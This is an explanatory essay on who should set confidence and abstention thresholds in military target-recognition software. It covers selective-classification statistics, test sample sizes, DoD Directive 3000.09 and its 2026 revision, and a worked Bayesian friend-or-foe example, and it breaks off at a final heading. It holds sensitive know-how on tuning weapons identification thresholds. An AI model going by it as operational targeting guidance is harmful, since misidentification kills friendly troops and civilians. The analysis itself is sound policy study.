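# Who sets the abstention threshold in military target recognition: engineers, program offices or commanders

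## What an abstention threshold does and who could set it

Automatic target recognition software takes in sensor data, such as radar returns or video, and assigns a class to each object it detects, such as a truck, a certain type of tank, or more broadly "friend" or "foe". The output can go to a weapon, an analyst's screen or a soldier's field of view. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) describes systems the US Army is developing to show threat assessments from such software in heads-up displays. Wrong labels can kill friendly troops and civilians, so designers often let the software abstain, which means it gives no identification. The case may then go to a person, lead to more sensing or get no follow-up.

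A target recognition system usually attaches a confidence score to each identification and abstains when the score falls below a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system abstain more often. Engineers and the program office (the acquisition organization that writes a system's requirements, buys it and manages changes to it) could fix the threshold before the system reaches the field. Commanders could instead set it as part of their orders on the use of force. A compromise would let commanders adjust it only within the tested range, meaning the span of settings for which test evidence exists.

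### From a score to an identification

*Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007), a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a recognizer that compares every detected object with a library of five entries, which Kerns nicknames Tiger, Panzer, T-72, Bradley and Clutter. Each object gets a score between 0 and 1 for its likeness to each entry. Some of the algorithms Kerns compares always name an entry. One names the best match only if its score reaches a minimum for that type of target, and otherwise returns "Unknown". Another abstains unless the best match leads the runner-up by some margin. A real system may therefore have several thresholds, and Kerns's tool lets the user change them and watch the results update.

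The general form is simple. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a classifier h, a scoring function g and a threshold τ. For an object x:

output = h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain

Two quantities describe how the system behaves at a given threshold. A declaration here is an identification that the system actually gives.

coverage = declarations ÷ all cases

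error among declarations = wrong declarations ÷ declarations

Technical papers such as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) call the second quantity selective risk. Military writers often call coverage the declaration rate.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95 are right (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*). Many raw scores are not calibrated. Kerns warns that his likeness scores are not probabilities, because they do not add up to one and an object can score high against every entry in the library. A score of 0.90 on such a scale has no fixed meaning until someone measures how often objects with that score are what the software called them.

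Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual calibration methods stretch or squeeze the scores but rarely change their order, which determines which objects drop out first as the threshold rises. Moving the threshold picks a point on a curve of accuracy against coverage. Improving the curve requires a better model or better data, so it can't be done by changing a setting in the field.

### What happens to 1,000 objects

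In an invented example, a recognition system processes 1,000 objects on a test range, first with the threshold at 0.90 and then at 0.97. The same system later processes another 1,000 objects in a harder theater, with more dust, more wreckage and vehicles in unfamiliar paint.

| Conditions | Threshold | Declarations | Coverage | Wrong | Error among declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 0.90 | 600 | 60% | 12 | 2% |
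| Test range | 0.97 | 350 | 35% | 3 | 0.9% |
| Harder theater | 0.90 | 400 | 40% | 24 | 6% |

On the test range, rejecting more cases lowers both error and coverage, as it usually does. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) starts from this trade-off. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 prevents 9 wrong identifications and gives up 241 correct ones.

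Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. The classic treatment is Chow's rule, from 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates it as a policy of abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from abstaining, which is the best policy under the rule. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, the threshold for the probability of being right is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should answer only if that probability exceeds 0.8.

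Whoever sets the threshold is judging, knowingly or not, how many abstentions are as bad as one wrong identification. Under the rule, a threshold of 0.90 implies 10 and a threshold of 0.97 implies about 33. In the example, the stricter setting adds 250 abstentions and prevents 9 errors, or roughly 28 abstentions for each error prevented. That trade is worth making for someone who puts the figure at 33, but not for someone who puts it at 10.

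Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead, much like the ones in Kerns's tool.

In the harder theater, keeping the threshold at 0.90 doubles the number of wrong identifications, from 12 to 24, even though the system identifies a third fewer objects. The scores may still be well calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.90 means only that each identification has at least a 90% chance of being right, so the error rate could be as high as 10%. It was 2% on the test range because many of the objects there were easy and scored far above 0.90. A shortage of easy objects could be enough to raise it to 6%.

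So threshold, coverage and error cannot all stay where they were, and "keep the setting we tested" turns out to be ambiguous. There are at least three policies it could mean:

- Fixing the threshold means holding 0.90 and living with 40% coverage and 6% error.
- Fixing the error means raising the threshold until only 2% of declarations are wrong again, which would push coverage below 40%, perhaps far below.
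- Fixing the coverage means lowering the threshold until 600 objects get a label. The additional 200 would all come from below 0.90, where mistakes are presumably more common.

An order to hold the threshold at 0.90 and a contract requirement of at most 2% error call for the same setting on the test range but different settings in the theater. Pugnana and colleagues distinguish two mathematical problems, maximizing coverage subject to a maximum error rate and minimizing error subject to a minimum coverage.

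It may be impossible to meet a requirement that sets both a minimum share of cases a system must answer and a maximum share of those answers that can be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study whether systems can be certified to meet both limits after conditions have shifted. For each error ceiling there is a largest coverage that anyone can certify, and beyond it the only valid result is a refusal to certify. In their simulations, halving the remaining margin to that limit roughly quadrupled the number of labeled cases they needed. When they tried the procedure on a question-answering system that moved from one set of questions to another based on news articles, the procedure refused to certify. The same arithmetic applies to military target recognition, though their subject is very different. They also point out that a system can satisfy an error ceiling by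 abstaining on nearly everything. A requirement that mentions only error could therefore be met by a system that is very safe but useless.

### Showing a candidate and permitting an attack

The same number can be used as a display threshold or an engagement threshold. A display threshold determines whether the software shows a candidate to an analyst. An engagement threshold determines whether an identification is good enough to permit an attack, either because a weapon acts on it directly or because orders make it sufficient grounds.

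If the display threshold is too low, analysts waste time on rocks and farm machinery. If it is too high, some objects never appear on the screen, so nobody reviews them. A low setting makes sense for display because a person still has to look at each object. If an engagement threshold is too low, people near a wrongly identified object can be harmed.

Muric and Minton analyze a scheme with two thresholds. The software dismisses cases that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They look for the pair of thresholds that makes the best use of a limited number of reviews. This limit matters in practice. In the invented example, moving from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the number of undecided objects from 400 to 650, and someone has to review them all. But Muric and Minton assume a reviewer who never errs, while a tired analyst can make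 mistakes. The display threshold also differs from the engagement threshold only as long as analysts really check the markers on the screen. If they approve every marker, the display threshold determines which objects are approved for engagement.

### The people who could decide

The developer, first in the chain, knows how the scores arise, including what went into the training data and which vehicles the model tends to confuse. The program office knows what the military asked for, what a change would cost and how much delay it would cause. Testers know how often the system was right at each setting and how little evidence they have at the strictest settings. In the invented example, 3 errors in 350 declarations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.5% for the true error rate. Senior reviewers, the officials who approve a weapon before development or fielding, can compare the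 system with other systems and policies they have judged. They are also better placed than an engineer for risk acceptance, a named official's formal decision to use a system despite a known remaining hazard.

Engineers and warfighters tend to look at different error rates. According to Kerns, programmers ask how often the system labels a real T-72 correctly, while operators ask how often an object labeled "T-72" really is one. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, calls these the "horizontal" engineering view and the "vertical" warfighter view, and builds both into one optimization. Bassham, Bauer and Miller (2006), in *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques*, had a similar aim, because evaluation methods at the time did not necessarily give users the better system.

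What separates the two views is the prior, the probability that an unknown object is hostile before anyone consults a sensor. The sensors contribute a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the readings are if the object is hostile than if it is friendly. The two combine by multiplication:

odds of hostile after the readings = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is 19 and half of the unknown objects in an area are hostile, the probability that a given object is hostile is 95%. If only a tenth are hostile, the same readings give 68%. Testers can measure the likelihood ratio on a range, but they can't measure the prior, the share of unknown objects that are hostile, for an area where nobody has fought yet. Laine's sensitivity analysis found that performance depends on both the prior and how much abstention the user will tolerate.

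*A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) offers one way to divide the work. The consequences of wrong labels are hard to quantify, so its method doesn't require numbers for them. The decision maker sets limits on performance, and the optimization finds thresholds that meet them. A commander could set those limits, and so have real control over the thresholds, without working with confidence scores.

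The theater commander is the first person in the chain who knows roughly what share of vehicles on a given road belongs to the enemy, how civilians move, and how much a missed target would matter this month. Two existing instruments for controlling force also apply at this level.

Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes rules of engagement as orders from higher authority on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The rules also define "positive identification" for a given setting, as *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains, so they are a natural place to set an abstention threshold. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders supplement them for a theater or mission. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference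 for US military lawyers, the supplements that only the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the head of a major command such as US Central Command) can issue are generally permissive, while subordinate commanders can issue only restrictive ones. If abstention thresholds followed this pattern, a unit commander could raise one but would need to ask a higher headquarters to lower it.

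The level of command that holds such powers can change during a war. In the campaign against ISIS, the commander of US Central Command at first had to decide how much risk was acceptable in any strike that might cause civilian casualties. The coalition later gave that decision to the task force commander or his deputy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported.

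A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five increasingly refined levels of analysis. Analysts stop at the first level that shows low risk, and at the fifth they estimate casualties. The President or the Secretary of Defense sets limits on acceptable collateral damage by order, and combatant commanders may issue their own limits where those orders set none. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a newer edition from July 2024, so some details may have changed.

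The estimate takes the identity of the target as given, so even a careful one does not protect people inside a misidentified truck. The first question in the 2015 method is whether positive identification exists, and a footnote states that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. The same instruction makes combatant commands responsible for their own positive-identification requirements. This does not oblige a command to write the requirement as a confidence score, but a theater commander could do so under existing authority.

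Below the theater level, the unit commander knows where friendly troops are at the time and whether another sensor or a patrol is free to take a second look. Because these conditions change, the harm done by an abstention can vary greatly from one day to the next. The operator knows the least about how the system performed in testing but the most about the object itself, such as whether it stopped at a checkpoint or has children walking beside it. Operators may have only seconds to use that knowledge, and a threshold that changes between missions gives them one more thing to track.

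## The case for fixing the threshold before fielding

Choosing the threshold before the system leaves the test range spares operators another setting to track. People who favor this treat the threshold as part of the tested configuration, along with the trained model, the sensors and the crew's procedures. Testers measured the error rate of that whole configuration, so if someone later changes the threshold, the unit is using a system that nobody has tested, even though the code is the same.

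Changing the threshold can matter more than a large software update, even though it is a single number. In the invented example of 1,000 objects on a test range, lowering it from 0.97 to 0.90 raised the number of wrong identifications from 3 to 12. No sensible program office would release a software patch that quadrupled the errors without testing it, and it's hard to see why a commander's threshold change with the same effect should need less testing.

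The extra identifications from the lower threshold are also wrong more often than the overall error rate suggests. Of the 250 added, 3.6% were wrong, compared with 0.9% of those that scored above 0.97. A test report that covered only the higher scores would contain no information about the added group.

Raising the threshold avoids that problem but leaves the crew with more undecided objects. Tests with 400 of them don't show how well the crew would deal with 650.

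### How many trials one setting needs

Suppose a requirement limits error among declarations to 1%, and testers want 95% confidence that the system meets it. The simplest plan is to collect a fixed number of declarations and accept the system only if all of them are right. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers need n to be so large that a system right at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

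(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Abstentions don't count toward n, because they provide no evidence of how often the system's labels are wrong. The number of trials needed is therefore n divided by coverage, so a system that abstains a lot needs many more trials.

| Limit on error among declarations | Errors the test plan allows | Declarations needed | Trials at 60% coverage | Trials at 20% coverage |
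|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | about 500 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | about 790 | about 2,370 |
| 1% | 3 | 773 | about 1,290 | about 3,870 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | about 5,000 | about 15,000 |

A plan that allows no errors often fails good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would make no errors in 299 declarations only about 22% of the time. Testers can allow a few errors, but they have to set the number before they start, and they need more cases. The 1,000-object test in the invented example was too small even for its strict setting. A plan that allows 3 errors needs 773 declarations, which at 35% coverage means about 2,200 objects.

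Testers can easily overlook the requirement that cases be independent. If they fly past 20 vehicles 15 times each, they have 300 results. But if the software gets a given vehicle either right every time or wrong every time, they have only 20 independent cases, and 20 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Real tests probably fall between these extremes, so 299 is a minimum. That figure also applies only to the conditions and the mix of objects on the range. Patriot air defense batteries, for example, had come through years of testing before they shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.

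This arithmetic is a stronger argument against lowering a threshold than against raising it. Suppose a system passes its test with 299 correct declarations, and a commander then raises the threshold until only half of those objects would still get a label. About 150 correct answers support the new setting, which is enough to show an error rate below 2% but not below 1%. Few people would worry much about that, since the objects that lose their labels are the ones with the lowest scores. If the commander lowers the threshold instead, the new declarations come from objects that the test may not have covered at all. However, if testers also logged the software's best guess for objects it declined to label, the same trials can yield error rates for several settings.

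### Why combat does not supply the missing evidence

Field experience often can't show a commander whether a new setting works, because the unit can't find out what its targets really were. The object may be far behind enemy lines. An attack can destroy the evidence, and video of the wreck may come from the same sensor whose data caused the software's mistake. An object that the system declined to label may drive away before anyone identifies it.

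Suppose a unit gets 10 identifications a week from its system and later learns the truth about one in five. These figures are invented, and for many units they are probably generous. The unit would need about 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to collect 299 confirmed cases. At a true error rate of 5%, the system would make about 75 wrong identifications in that time. A commander who changed the threshold every month would have about nine confirmed cases per setting, and even nine correct identifications out of nine are compatible with an error rate as high as 28%.

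The confirmed cases would not be a fair sample either, because units find out about objects they can walk up to and mistakes that other people notice. A strike on a school in Iran became public in 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the United States hit it by mistake because reportedly outdated data listed it as a military facility. The error was in the data, not in recognition software, but it shows what kind of mistake comes to light. If a unit misidentifies a truck on an empty road at night and fires on it, no one on its side may ever find out.

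Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, argued in April 2026 that a targeting algorithm in an unfamiliar environment will give confident but wrong answers, and that neither the operator nor the system can reliably flag them in real time. The group therefore wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document that lists known failure modes and appropriate uses. That document could also include the abstention threshold and its measured error rate, though evidence from realistic trials may not be available before a contract is awarded.

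By pooling their results, fifty such units could collect 299 confirmed cases in about three weeks. But they could do this only if they all used the same threshold, which favors a common setting over one that each commander picks. The larger sample would still omit undiscovered mistakes.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy in this area is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and identify candidates. The directive's testing rules cover both kinds, but not unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems, so recognition software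 on an analyst's screen could be exempt.

Several provisions of the directive support a fixed threshold. Weapons must undergo realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Combatant commanders must then use them in a way consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training, which is the closest the directive comes to a rule against untested settings.

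The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" with a number. The 95% in the calculations above is a statistical convention that no official is bound to follow. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it used the word "ensure", which was a stronger requirement.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering might eventually supply a number. The directive makes this official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this to help answer how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon must be to win approval. But making this a research priority is weaker than ordering that a minimum be set for every weapon. "Threshold" here also refers to how well a system must perform, not to a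 confidence score. A rule that at most 1% of declarations may be wrong would limit which scores a program office could choose, but the office would still have to pick one.

The directive doesn't require the strictest possible setting either. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It explicitly rules out the idea that a weapon should reach the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

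After fielding, the military services must provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the system's design or operating environment calls for more testing. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects for a report in October 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned guidelines from a separate 2021 memo, so the answers don't establish that anyone broke the directive. But they suggest that a program office can't assume that monitoring will happen.

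Many autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research and engineering under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles.

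The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause and notes that, under the 2023 wording, any one of the senior officials involved can request a waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the separate section on testing still applies.

### Whether moving a threshold modifies the system

The directive doesn't mention confidence thresholds, so whether changing one requires new tests or a new senior review depends on how people read its general terms.

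The argument for new tests starts with the directive's rule that any change after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse. Abstention is surely a safety feature, since it keeps the system from identifying targets on weak evidence, and a lower threshold weakens it. The directive also calls for additional testing of "each new or revised operating state", which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A threshold is a variable, so on a plain reading, a system set to 0.90 is in a different state from the same system set to 0.97.

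On the opposite reading, a commander who uses a control that the designers built in is operating the system, not changing it. Scharre notes that the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot have modes with different levels of autonomy. Nobody would call it a modification when a crew switches between tested modes. The term "operating state" may also refer to modes like these. The directive mentions a "state transition matrix", which describes a system's ability to move from one state to another. Such a table makes little sense if every possible threshold value is a separate state, though it would suit a handful of modes such as searching, tracking and engaging.

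This narrower reading may not help the commander much. If the states are searching, tracking and engaging, an engagement threshold helps determine when the system goes from tracking to engaging. Moving the threshold arguably changes the transition matrix, and such changes "may require whole system follow-on" operational testing. A counterargument is that the threshold affects how often the system makes the transition, not whether it can. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have a large say in any dispute, because these requirements apply as that office directs.

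The case for a new senior review is weaker. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the approval, so that it falls outside what the reviewers approved. The threshold is part of the rule that turns scores into identifications, so it is arguably part of the algorithm. Before development, the reviewers must also verify that the system's "target selection and engagement logic", together with its intended use, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They can hardly do that without knowing how confident the system has to be to identify a target. If they approved a weapon expecting about 1% of its identifications to be wrong, a threshold that doubles that rate looks like a substantial difference.

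Engineers, though, usually distinguish an algorithm from its settings, and a small change to the threshold could hardly count as substantial. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an adjustable threshold is one way to do that. If the reviewers knew about the control when they approved the weapon, using the control stays within that approval.

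On balance, the text gives good support for testing an untested threshold, but much less for sending every change back to senior officials. Senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which probably include many systems that use recognition software, though loosening the threshold may still require a named official to accept the added risk.

Precedents would help settle the matter, but none are public. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss how the review process applied to specific weapons. Much also depends on the service building the weapon, because the service submits it for review. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service asks. The simplest remedy would be for each approval to state the threshold, or the permitted range, explicitly, so that little is left to interpret.

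### The 2026 order to revise the directive

These provisions may not last. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must then review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December, but it may have finished one without publicizing it.

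A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). He pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from AI systems that only recommend targets. Less testing would weaken the case for a fixed threshold, because that case depends on good evidence for the number chosen. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

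Much of the debate has been about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's own statements provide some evidence of this disagreement. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the 2023 text defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how people use it. The directive counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will find only the targets an operator selected.

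CSIS would go further than Tan and treat the software kill chain as a weapon system. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either change could apply the directive's testing rules to the display threshold in software that suggests targets to analysts. Those rules may not cover it now, because the software may not count as part of a weapon.

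The Senate's bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, NOTUS reported in June, when the bill had not yet reached the floor. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop those rules by revising its own directive.

### One setting for every mission

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that no single number suits every mission. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away could lose the ship if the system abstains, so they might consider five abstentions as bad as one wrong identification. Under Chow's rule, that implies a threshold of 0.80. A patrol in a crowded town can wait ten minutes for another drone to take a look, so it might consider 100 abstentions as bad as one wrong identification, which implies 0.99. A compromise of 0.90 would be too strict for the ship and too loose for the patrol.

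Supporters of fixed settings can reply that the program office should field several versions, each with a fixed threshold tested for its own mission. This fits the directive well, since senior approval already depends on the intended missions, environments and targets. A commander would pick the version for the mission but could not change its threshold.

This approach requires more testing. Three versions with coverage of 60%, 35% and 20% would together need about 2,850 trials if each had to show an error rate below 1% without making a single mistake. The versions are for different conditions, so a trial in open desert would provide little evidence for the version meant for towns. With a limit of 0.1%, the total would rise to about 28,500 trials, which few programs could afford unless simulation can replace most of the live ones.

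Separate versions also return some of the decision to commanders. An officer who wants a looser setting in a town could select the version for open country. The program office would need to write down where each version applies, and someone would have to enforce those limits. Still, this power is much narrower than a free choice of threshold, because every option has been tested and it is easy to record who selected it.

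The reply is weakest for a mission that nobody foresaw. The directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a system quickly, so its drafters expected changes after fielding. Entering a new threshold takes minutes, but running 1,500 trials to test it takes 30 working days at a range that can run 50 a day. During those six weeks the unit would have to use the strictest version it has, or do without the system.

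## The case for letting commanders set the threshold

A war can change in less than the six weeks that retesting takes. Ralston gives an example in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. In his base case, 90% of the unknown aircraft in an area are friendly. After several days of a successful air campaign, that share could reach 99%. The same sensor readings would then be less likely to come from a hostile aircraft, because hardly any are left.

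People who want commanders to set the threshold base their argument on this kind of change. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many of the unknown objects are hostile. Both vary from place to place and from week to week, and people in the theater find out first. Ralston expresses this argument in arithmetic, which also makes it easier to see where the argument fails.

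### Four sensors and 54 combined readings

The example is an air defense system with four sources of information: an electronic query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, a human observer, reports from other units over a data network, and noncooperative target recognition. Noncooperative target recognition classifies an aircraft without help from it and is the closest of the four to automatic target recognition. Ralston made up the performance figures for illustration.

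| Source | Reading | Chance if friendly | Chance if hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic query | Friendly reply | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Electronic query | No reply | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Visual observation | Friend | 50% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Visual observation | Hostile | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Visual observation | Unclear | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Noncooperative recognition | Friend | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
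| Noncooperative recognition | Hostile | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Noncooperative recognition | Unclear | 55% | 60% | 1.09 |
| Data network | Friend | 70% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Data network | Hostile | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Data network | Unclear | 25% | 75% | 3 |

A missing reply to the query is evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because hostile aircraft are 2.25 times more likely not to reply. An unclear network report is stronger evidence.

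The query has two possible readings and each of the other three sources has three, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. Ralston assumes that the sources err independently, so the likelihood ratio of a combination is the product of the ratios of its readings. The most incriminating combination is no reply plus three "hostile" readings, at 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270. If the network report is unclear and the other readings stay the same, the product is 202.5. The third-highest product is 54.

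A complete identification rule states, for each of the 54 combinations, whether to declare the aircraft hostile. There are 2^54 such rules, or about 18 quadrillion, but Ralston narrows them to 55. He starts with the rule "never declare hostile" and adds combinations one at a time, from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest, until the rule is "always declare hostile". No other rule catches more hostile aircraft than one of these 55 without also declaring more friends hostile. Choosing among them means choosing a threshold for the likelihood ratio.

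Military orders have traditionally stated such rules in words. One of Ralston's examples allows engagement only if the observer or the noncooperative recognition indicates "hostile" and neither the query nor the network indicates "friend". With the sensors above, that rule would catch 55.6% of hostile aircraft and wrongly declare 1.74% of friends hostile. The nearest rule on the ranked list catches 55.9% and wrongly declares 1.62%, so the verbal rule is nearly as good. However, the verbal rule doesn't adjust to the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. If 90% of the unknown aircraft are friends, 22% of those it declares hostile are friendly, and that share rises to 76% if 99% of the unknown aircraft are friends.

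### The least-cost threshold

Ralston uses five labels from a system then in development for the Navy's Aegis ships: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an attack, so the three "unknown" labels work like abstentions in the decision to engage, although they tell the crew more than a plain "unknown" would.

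Every pairing of a label with a true identity has a cost, and the goal is the lowest expected total. Suppose the system currently gives some combination of readings the label "assume enemy". Switching that combination to "hostile" adds a cost whenever the aircraft is really a friend, and saves a cost whenever it is really hostile. The switch pays if

likelihood ratio > (friends ÷ hostiles) × (added cost if friendly ÷ cost saved if hostile)

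The added cost is c(hostile | friend) − c(assume enemy | friend), where c(label | identity) is the cost of giving that label to an aircraft with that true identity. The cost saved is c(assume enemy | hostile) − c(hostile | hostile). The scanned text of the paper omits a minus sign from the formula, which would make the threshold negative. The version here reproduces Ralston's results.

When 90% of aircraft are friends, the first factor is 9. Under Ralston's illustrative values, declaring a friend hostile does nine times as much additional harm as leaving a hostile aircraft at "assume enemy", so the second factor is also 9. The threshold for "hostile" is therefore 9 × 9 = 81. The same method gives 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9 for the other thresholds.

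| Label | Likelihood ratio | Share of friends | Share of hostiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | above 81 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Unknown evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | below 0.9 | 88.3% | 8.7% |

Only two of the 54 combinations, at 270 and 202.5, exceed the threshold of 81. If 1,000 of 10,000 unknown aircraft were hostile, the system would correctly declare about 128 of them hostile and wrongly declare about 5 friendly aircraft hostile. About 4% of its "hostile" declarations would therefore be wrong.

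These boundaries make the system abstain often. It labels about 650 hostile aircraft "assume enemy" along with about 400 friends, and someone has to tell them apart. It also labels 87 hostile aircraft "friend". These are poor results from modest sensors, but under Ralston's assumptions no other boundaries would have a lower expected loss.

### How the mix and the stakes move the setting

If 99% of the unknown aircraft are friends, the first factor in the formula rises from 9 to 99, and the threshold rises to 891. The strongest possible evidence still reaches only 270, so the system never declares anything hostile. Ralston concludes that "never engage" is an appropriate rule in that case. With these sensors and costs, the rule becomes "never engage" when friends make up about 97% of the unknown aircraft.

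A cost factor of 9 means that the system should declare an aircraft hostile only if it is at least 90% likely to be hostile. This requirement is the same whether 90% or 99% of the unknowns are friends. The strongest combination of readings gives a probability of about 97% in the first case but only 73% in the second.

The next table compares a threshold adjusted to the mix with one fixed at 81, keeping the costs the same throughout. The third column converts each threshold into a confidence score for a well-calibrated recognizer whose scores assume that half of all unknown objects are hostile.

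| Friends among unknowns | Least-cost threshold | As a confidence score | Hostiles declared hostile | Error among "hostile" declarations | Error if the threshold stays at 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.90 | 56% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 81 | 0.988 | 13% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 891 | 0.9989 | 0% | no declarations | 32% |

If a program office had fixed the threshold at 81, that setting would suit the second row. In the third, about one in three aircraft declared "hostile" would be friendly. In the first, the fixed setting would produce very few errors but catch only 13% of hostile aircraft, compared with 56% at the better setting. During a heavy attack, the additional missed aircraft could kill far more people than the prevented errors would have.

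Changing the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose the mix stays at 90% friends, but enemy aircraft are closing on a crowded port, and the commander now thinks wrongly declaring a friend hostile does only three times as much harm as missing a hostile aircraft. The threshold falls from 81 to 27. The system then catches 49% of the hostile aircraft, but 15% of the aircraft it declares hostile are friends. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is in the port and what the attackers are carrying, which engineers can't learn on a test range.

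In Ralston's own severe-threat case, half of the unknowns are hostile, and labeling a hostile aircraft "friend" is as bad as labeling a friend "hostile". Many more combinations then lead to a "hostile" declaration, and fewer lead to "friend". Treating a mistaken "friend" label as a worse error moves only the boundary for "friend", so the extra "hostile" declarations come from the larger share of hostile aircraft.

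### Who supplies which number

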